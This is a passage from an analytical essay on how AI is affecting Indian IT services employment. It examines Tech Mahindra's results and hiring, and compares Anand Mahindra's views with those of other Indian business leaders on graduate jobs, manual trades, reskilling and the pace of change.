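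One would expect this if AI were replacing junior engineers, but Tech Mahindra's managers also gave other reasons. The chief financial officer, Rohit Anand, credited the higher margin to pricing, productivity on fixed-price projects, lower overheads and favourable exchange rates, among other things. Soneja said slow growth had made it harder to bring in graduates. IT services companies traditionally staff projects as a pyramid, with many inexpensive juniors under a few experienced people, and it is easier to add juniors when there is new work to give them.

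Tech Mahindra's employees average about nine years' experience. An analyst teased the managers by asking when their "inefficient pyramid" had become a strategic advantage. Joshi replied that clients now valued people who understood their old systems. That helps experienced engineers, but a company that recruits few graduates will eventually run short of experienced staff. Soneja expected to hire more graduates this year.

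Growth has since improved. Business Today's *Tech Mahindra Q2 results* (2026) reports that revenue rose 15.6% from a year earlier to 161.8 billion rupees in July to September 2026, and operating profit rose 40.5%. Business Standard put growth at 7.2%, well ahead of the company's large rivals. The weaker rupee probably explains most of the difference between the two growth figures, since Tech Mahindra earns most of its revenue abroad. The company also added 1,928 employees, its first increase in a year.

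If Soneja's 7% productivity gain applied to the whole company and prices stayed the same, headcount would fall by roughly 6% with revenue growth of 0.6%, while growth of 7.2% would be just enough to keep it steady. Tech Mahindra can probably add jobs at its current pace of growth, but only while AI's productivity gains remain modest.

The recovery supports Mahindra's argument only if the growth comes from new demand. In April Anand said the industry was growing mainly through consolidation deals, in which clients give more of their work to fewer suppliers. When Tech Mahindra wins such a deal, another supplier usually loses the work. Anand also said he saw few deals to transform clients' businesses. By October the brokerage Motilal Oswal was also citing demand for AI projects, which is closer to what Mahindra predicted.

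### Pressure on prices

At the 2026 AGM, a shareholder pointed out that Tech Mahindra's discounts to clients had risen by 50% in a year, to 17.5 billion rupees. Mahindra's reply covered provisions and impairments but not the discounts, so it is unclear whether AI contributed to them. Joshi had said in April that some clients wanted larger productivity savings in the later years of their contracts, though most did not.

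Other companies face similar pressure. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the IT services company LTM, said competition had pushed prices for traditional large contracts to a level that was becoming "a bit unmanageable". Vasu thought AI had reduced prices and revenue for traditional work while helping companies protect their margins. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that operating margins in July to September held steady at 24% at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the companies, and at 21% at Infosys. Clients and shareholders each seem to be getting part of the savings from AI.

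Tech Mahindra is also changing what it charges for. Under its "service token" model, a client buys a unit of finished work, such as part of the process of paying suppliers, at a price that reflects how much people and AI each contribute. The price can fall as AI does more of the work. The model lets the company earn money from work done by AI, and its revenue will depend less on how many people it employs.

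### Hiring and layoffs across the industry

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). This is evidence against the prediction that AI will soon kill the industry. But TCS's decision to lay off nearly 20,000 people made the 2025 figure unusually low, and many new graduates start work between July and September.

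TCS has now grown for three quarters in a row and employs 598,056 people (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). HCLTech added 6,450 people in July to September, after losing 3,292 in the previous quarter. It took on 6,136 graduates and reached a record headcount of 230,339, up 1.6% from a year earlier (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026). Infosys added 4,480 people in the quarter but only 551 over the year (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026), although it had recruited 8,000 graduates since April. Wipro's headcount fell sharply.

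Weak demand explains much of the slow growth. Vasu said demand had not recovered and expected the five companies to add fewer people this year than in any other year of the past decade. He also found that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs saw no material evidence that AI had changed how the companies operate or staff their work.

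That evidence is less reassuring than it looks. If AI raises output per employee by 20% and competition forces prices down by about 17%, revenue per employee stays the same. Headcount and revenue would then move together, as Vasu observed, even though each project needed less labour.

AI's effect is clearest in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, said companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience in these jobs than they were replacing, which she attributed to AI reducing the need for routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing at about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen 3%, so hiring for other roles must have fallen by more than 3%. Sharma warned that people who lose traditional jobs may lack the skills for the new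 ones. That is a problem for Mahindra's promise of redeployment, because a manual tester can't become a security specialist after one short course.

Earlier overhiring is harder to measure. HCLTech's latest quarterly increase was its largest since 2022, when the pandemic hiring boom was ending. Companies that overhired during that boom would have grown slowly afterwards even without AI, and none of these figures separates the two effects.

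Indian IT companies are getting some new AI work. Helping technology companies build and refine AI models now makes up nearly a tenth of Tech Mahindra's business process services, which run tasks such as finance and customer support for clients. AI brings in over a tenth of TCS's revenue, and HCLTech's revenue from what it calls advanced AI rose 78% in a year, to $219 million. But some of this may be existing work that now involves AI. Tech Mahindra does not publish its AI revenue, and Soneja said that a credible number is difficult to produce because nearly every project uses AI in some form.

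### Is AI still hard to deploy?

Mahindra's case depends most on his claim that AI is hard to deploy in large companies. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and Tech Mahindra already uses AI on the old systems he described. When it took over work for the insurer AIA, it fed two to three years of incident logs into a model, which smoothed a potentially complex handover. It is also using AI to modernise an old mainframe system for the logistics company TForce. These projects bring in revenue, but they also show that old software is becoming less of an obstacle.

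Regulation and responsibility may be more lasting obstacles. Someone still has to decide what data an agent may use and to answer for its mistakes, and a client may prefer to pay an outside company to take on part of that risk. This work needs experienced people the client trusts, but probably not the large teams that have made IT services such a big employer.

The best evidence for Mahindra's claim may be the 7% productivity gain that Soneja cited. Tech Mahindra has trained most of its employees in AI and gives its engineers leading coding tools, yet its measured gain was far smaller than the tools' abilities would suggest. If even a specialist finds it hard to turn AI into higher productivity, its clients probably need help. But the figure dates from April, and the tools have improved since. If deployment becomes easy, clients will have less reason to hire Tech Mahindra, and the company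 will need fewer people for the projects it does win.

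## Where other Indian business leaders agree and disagree with him

Mahindra lets chief executives run his companies, and two of them have discussed AI at work in more practical detail than he has.

### Inside the Mahindra Group

Mohit Joshi of Tech Mahindra is more openly optimistic about jobs than Mahindra, his chairman. "The demand for human labor will not go away," he said in March 2026, as Ahmed reported in *An AI jobs apocalypse?* (2026). Joshi expects companies to spend three to five years simplifying and modernising their systems, and to keep investing in their data after that, so he sees no "immediate headcount impacts" from higher productivity. Later, if AI fulfils its promise, he expects faster economic growth to create more opportunities. In support, Ahmed cited the Millennium Bug, when many people predicted that technology spending would fall once companies had prepared their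 computers for the year 2000, but it kept rising. That precedent concerns spending rather than jobs, though, and in 2000 only people could do the extra work. Joshi's company also sells the modernisation he describes.

Anish Shah, who runs the whole group, talks mostly about factories. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI tests every weld in the group's plants and has raised their uptime by 10–15%, according to Business Today's *How Mahindra Is Using AI To Build Better Cars, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). A plant that runs 12% more of the time with the same crew makes about 12% more cars, so the jobs are safe as long as customers buy the extra cars. Shah reported stronger bookings. In July he told Mahindra & Mahindra's shareholders that AI was redefining "the nature of work itself", according to Rediff's *How Mahindra Group Is Embracing AI For Global Leadership* (2026). He did not predict what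 technicians would earn in either account.

### Leaders at other companies

C. Vijayakumar runs HCLTech, which wants investors to believe that AI will raise its profits. Nandan Nilekani chairs Infosys and needs clients to keep hiring it. N. R. Narayana Murthy founded Infosys but no longer runs it, so he can ask for commitments he would not have to meet. Sridhar Vembu co-founded Zoho, which sells ready-made business software and could lose customers if AI lets them write their own. N. Chandrasekaran wrote to employees as chairman of the Tata Group, which owns TCS as well as car and steel makers.

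In the table, a dash means that a leader took no clear position in the relevant speeches, posts and letters.

| Leader | Staff needed for IT growth | Graduate jobs | Machines and manual work | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahindra | Sets no headcount target | — | AI cannot replace the trades | Gives no dates |
| Joshi | No immediate fall in headcount | Smaller share of juniors | — | Three to five years of modernisation |
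| Shah | — | — | AI tests welds and raises uptime | Adopt at scale now |
| Vijayakumar | No extra staff for growth of 3–5% | — | Robots can do some dangerous work | Old model is already over |
| Nilekani | People in different roles | — | Jobs in small businesses are safer | Adoption takes years |
| Murthy | Redeploy people whose tasks AI takes | Keep hiring, though mass hiring may not return soon | — | Routine tasks are already going |
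| Vembu | One person may do the work of ten | — | Automation creates an income problem | Prepare now |
| Chandrasekaran | "Human + AI" | — | New factories are "AI-first" | — |

### Can IT services grow without hiring?

Vijayakumar has been the bluntest about the staffing model. In February 2025 he told an industry conference that time was "already up" for the model in which revenue and staff had grown together for 30 years, according to PTI's *Time is up for Indian IT industry's current biz model* (2025). HCLTech had been challenging its employees to do twice the work with half the workforce, or four times the output per person.

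His forecast a year later was much more modest. He said HCLTech could grow by 3–5% without adding people, but would need to hire to grow faster (Panda, 2026, *AI-driven productivity may deliver 3–5% growth without adding staff*). In a February 2026 interview published by HCLTech, he estimated that AI would reduce the industry's existing revenue by 2–3%, and said that new AI work could more than make up for it (Ismail, 2026, *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve*). If the 2–3% reduction comes from lower prices, each person would have to produce about 5–8% more for the company to grow by 3–5% with the same staff. That is close to the 7% gain Tech Mahindra reported, and far below a fourfold gain. Vijayakumar also predicted a "significantly smaller workforce", but HCLTech's headcount has since reached a record.

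Nilekani gives the most detailed version of Mahindra's argument. He told investors in February 2026 that large companies spend 60–80% of their IT budgets on maintaining old systems (Infosys, 2026). Some depend on contractors in their seventies because nobody else understands the software. He argued that AI makes it cheaper to modernise those systems, and that clients will increasingly have Infosys build software they used to buy. Testers and developers would move into new roles, such as AI engineer. But Nilekani's clients want to cut maintenance to 30–40% of their budgets. Maintenance is much of what IT services companies do, so they would have to win enough new work to replace it, and AI would write much of the new code.

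Nilekani's public remarks on jobs are hard to reconcile. In August 2026 he predicted that large Indian corporations would lose jobs to automation and AI, as Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) reported. In October he dismissed fears for jobs in IT services as "hogwash", although Infosys is a very large corporation. He said the need for companies like Infosys was greater than ever, Rediff reported, which is a claim about demand for the companies rather than about jobs. Mahindra similarly answered mostly about the industry when a shareholder asked about people at his 2025 AGM.

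Vembu thinks AI can reduce hiring even where it replaces no workers. He wrote in August that "the money that would have gone to new employees" now pays for AI and data centres, according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why AI Is Not Creating New IT Jobs* (2026). By October he was warning that one person with AI could do the work of ten in any job done on a computer. But he said businesses that could never afford a software engineer might now hire one, so the other nine would not necessarily be out of work. IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) also reported that Zoho had cut its marketing budget and told staff not to expect their usual pay rises. If one engineer can replace ten, customers would have to order ten times as much software to keep everyone employed, and in August Vembu had questioned whether a saturated market needed more software.

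Mahindra's view is closest to Nilekani's here, though Mahindra has avoided forecasting headcount. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha, concluded that the link between revenue and staff "visibly broke" in the year to March 2026, but Vasu found in October that the two were still growing roughly together. Vijayakumar's threshold offers a better test. If the large companies grow by 8% or more at constant prices and exchange rates and still don't hire, Vembu's warning will look more accurate than Nilekani's reassurance. Steady hiring at 3% growth would support Nilekani's view.

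### Will there be jobs for new graduates?

Murthy has addressed graduate hiring most directly. In a lecture on 4 December 2026, he said that AI was taking over the routine coding, testing and documentation that had employed much of India's software workforce. He accepted that mass graduate recruitment might not return soon, but warned that an industry that stopped hiring young people would have "no architects ten years from now", as Pavithran reported in *Will AI replace IT jobs?* (2026). A year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Routine jobs will be lost as new tech gains ground*, he had stressed that companies would grow if they used AI to assist workers, although some routine jobs would go.

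Joshi expects companies to have a "bulging middle" instead of the traditional pyramid, with people who have five to ten years' experience becoming more valuable. But in 2032, those people can only come from today's juniors. Each company can save money by letting its rivals train graduates and then hiring them away, and if every company does this, all of them will run short of experienced staff. Murthy's appeal to the industry's long-term interest does not remove that incentive.

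Nilekani wants juniors to learn to work without AI tools first, so that they understand what the tools do. This would make juniors more expensive, because a trainee who writes code by hand for six months produces less than a colleague with an AI agent.

Joshi's forecast also seems to conflict with Neeti Sharma's finding that many experienced people in routine IT work are losing their jobs. Both can be right if experience is valuable only when it includes knowledge of a client's business or old systems. Mahindra has not said in his main statements whether entry-level IT jobs will survive, even though he addressed graduates in August. The share of new graduates in each company's workforce over several years would show whether employers are following Murthy's advice. One strong quarter of hiring would not be enough evidence, because graduates often start in batches.

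### Are manual workers safe from machines?

HCLTech already sells technology that could weaken Mahindra's case for the trades. Vijayakumar calls it "physical AI", meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act on them. He told Panda that these systems could help with facilities management, remote surgery and safety in mines and ports, and he told HCLTech's interviewer that autonomous robots were working in hazardous industrial sites. Facilities management employs electricians and plumbers, who are among the workers Mahindra considers hardest to replace. But physical AI brings in only a little over $100 million of HCLTech's roughly $15 billion in annual revenue, and Vijayakumar's description of it as a "trillion-dollar opportunity" is partly a sales pitch. A robot that inspects a dangerous tunnel may also make a technician's job safer without replacing the technician.

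Chandrasekaran shares Mahindra's enthusiasm for manufacturing. In a New Year letter published by Tata Group (2026), he recalled predicting "a coming golden age in Indian manufacturing" and listed ten new factories, with six more under construction. All the new factories are to be "AI-first" to improve quality and productivity, so manufacturing could boom in India without a matching boom in factory jobs. Vembu argued that automation makes goods affordable but leaves the economy with the problem of how people will earn the income to buy them.

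Nilekani said in September that large companies will use AI to reduce headcount, so India should create millions of small businesses that would "AI-proof an economy", according to IANS's *India should create millions of small businesses to "AI‑proof" jobs* (2026). His view overlaps with Mahindra's because a roadside garage is both a small business and a place where people work with their hands. But a shopkeeper with no trade would be safe only in Nilekani's account. Small businesses may also keep people employed because their labour is too cheap to be worth automating, which is the opposite of a gold-collar premium.

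Employment data from ports, mines and large buildings that install these machines would help settle the matter. Mahindra's argument gains support if they hire more technicians at higher pay, but if they need fewer technicians at each site, dexterity is becoming less of a protection against job losses.

### Who should pay for reskilling?

Murthy puts the responsibility mainly on employers. When AI takes over a task, he said, the company must first move the worker to "higher-value work". He also wants industry to offer paid apprenticeships and companies to publish how many people they redeploy each year. Colleges should keep courses up to date, and students should learn mathematics, clear communication and how to check AI's output, according to IANS's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job* (2026).

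Redeployment numbers would be more informative than Mahindra's figures on AI certificates, but they could mislead on their own. A company could announce that it had redeployed 1,000 people without mentioning that another 4,000 had left after it automated their tasks. It should publish both totals, along with the pay of the people it redeployed.

Nilekani also told investors that companies must reskill their workforces. He presented this as good execution, whereas Murthy called it a duty. Shah also discussed the need for reskilling at Davos, according to Business Today's *Mahindra Group CEO & MD Anish Shah On AI Boom, CEO Mood* (2026).

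Vembu focuses more on income support from the state than on training. He expects growing political pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and sees elements of it in India already. His reasoning challenges the other leaders' faith in training, because training cannot create the missing jobs if AI leaves the industry needing far fewer engineers.

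Mahindra spreads the cost among employers, donors and government. He has promised that Tech Mahindra will redeploy its staff, puts his own money into Mahindra University, and chairs a skills university that the state of Telangana runs with private companies. He has not said who should support workers whose employers have no other work for them. Employers' training may be enough if most displaced workers find jobs with similar pay within a year, but Vembu's case for public support becomes much stronger if many remain out of work after retraining.

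### How fast will the change come?

Joshi called predictions of 80% productivity gains in five years a "dangerous fantasy", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI's Productivity Promises Face a Reality Check*. An 80% gain in output per worker over five years is about 12.5% a year. If the 7% gain measured at his own company, Tech Mahindra, took one year, repeating it for five years would give 40%. The prediction he rejects would therefore require less than twice Tech Mahindra's annual gain, which is ambitious but hardly a fantasy when the tools are improving so quickly.

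Nilekani argues that companies change far more slowly than technology. He noted that self-driving cars first competed in a desert race in 2004 and still operate in only a few American cities, and joked that they would reach Bengaluru in 2047. This example makes his argument look stronger than it is, since a bank can test an AI agent on old records without endangering anyone. He also said that AI now lets companies modernise old systems faster and more cheaply, which should shorten the delay he describes.

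Shah wants the Mahindra Group to adopt AI faster, and told shareholders that this was no time for "incremental experimentation at the margins". Joshi was talking about how soon AI will affect jobs, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But if Tech Mahindra's clients adopt AI as quickly as Shah advises, Joshi's timeline of three to five years will shorten.

Mahindra has given no timetable. His comparison with earlier technology cycles suggests gradual adjustment, while Vembu tells people to prepare for a "painful" rebalancing. On Joshi's timetable, which is the easiest to check, modernisation work should keep people busy until about 2029 to 2031. A sharp fall in headcount before then, while clients were still modernising, would be strong evidence against it.

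### What is distinctive in his view

Mahindra told his audience in Telangana that he was taking a "contrarian view", TelecomTalk reported. His view of manual work is contrarian among these eight leaders, since none of the others predicts in these statements that mechanics and technicians will match office workers in pay and prestige. Shah and Chandrasekaran make the fairer comparison because they lead groups that build cars, while the other five are best known for running or founding software companies and have few mechanics to recruit. Both write about what AI will do for factories, but neither says that technicians will earn as much as engineers.

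The idea is more common outside this group. Mahindra took his main example from Ford's Jim Farley, and Modi has also called for greater respect for the trades. Nilekani argued in February 2026 that blue-collar resentment wrecked globalisation and that white-collar resentment could do the same to AI, according to Business Today's *White-collar worker resentment could wreck AI* (2026). He and Mahindra both see office workers as newly vulnerable. In response, Nilekani wants AI to visibly improve health care, education and farm incomes, while Mahindra would raise the standing of other kinds of work.

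Several other leaders have been more specific than Mahindra about job losses. Murthy named the tasks that AI is taking over and accepted that mass graduate hiring may not return soon. Vijayakumar said how much his company could grow without hiring, and Vembu said that one-tenth of the workers could possibly do the same work. None of them predicted how many jobs India would lose by a given date. Chandrasekaran did not mention job losses in his New Year letter, although TCS had announced thousands of layoffs in 2025. Mahindra has cited a figure for Ford's vacancies, but none for the jobs that AI might remove at Tech Mahindra.
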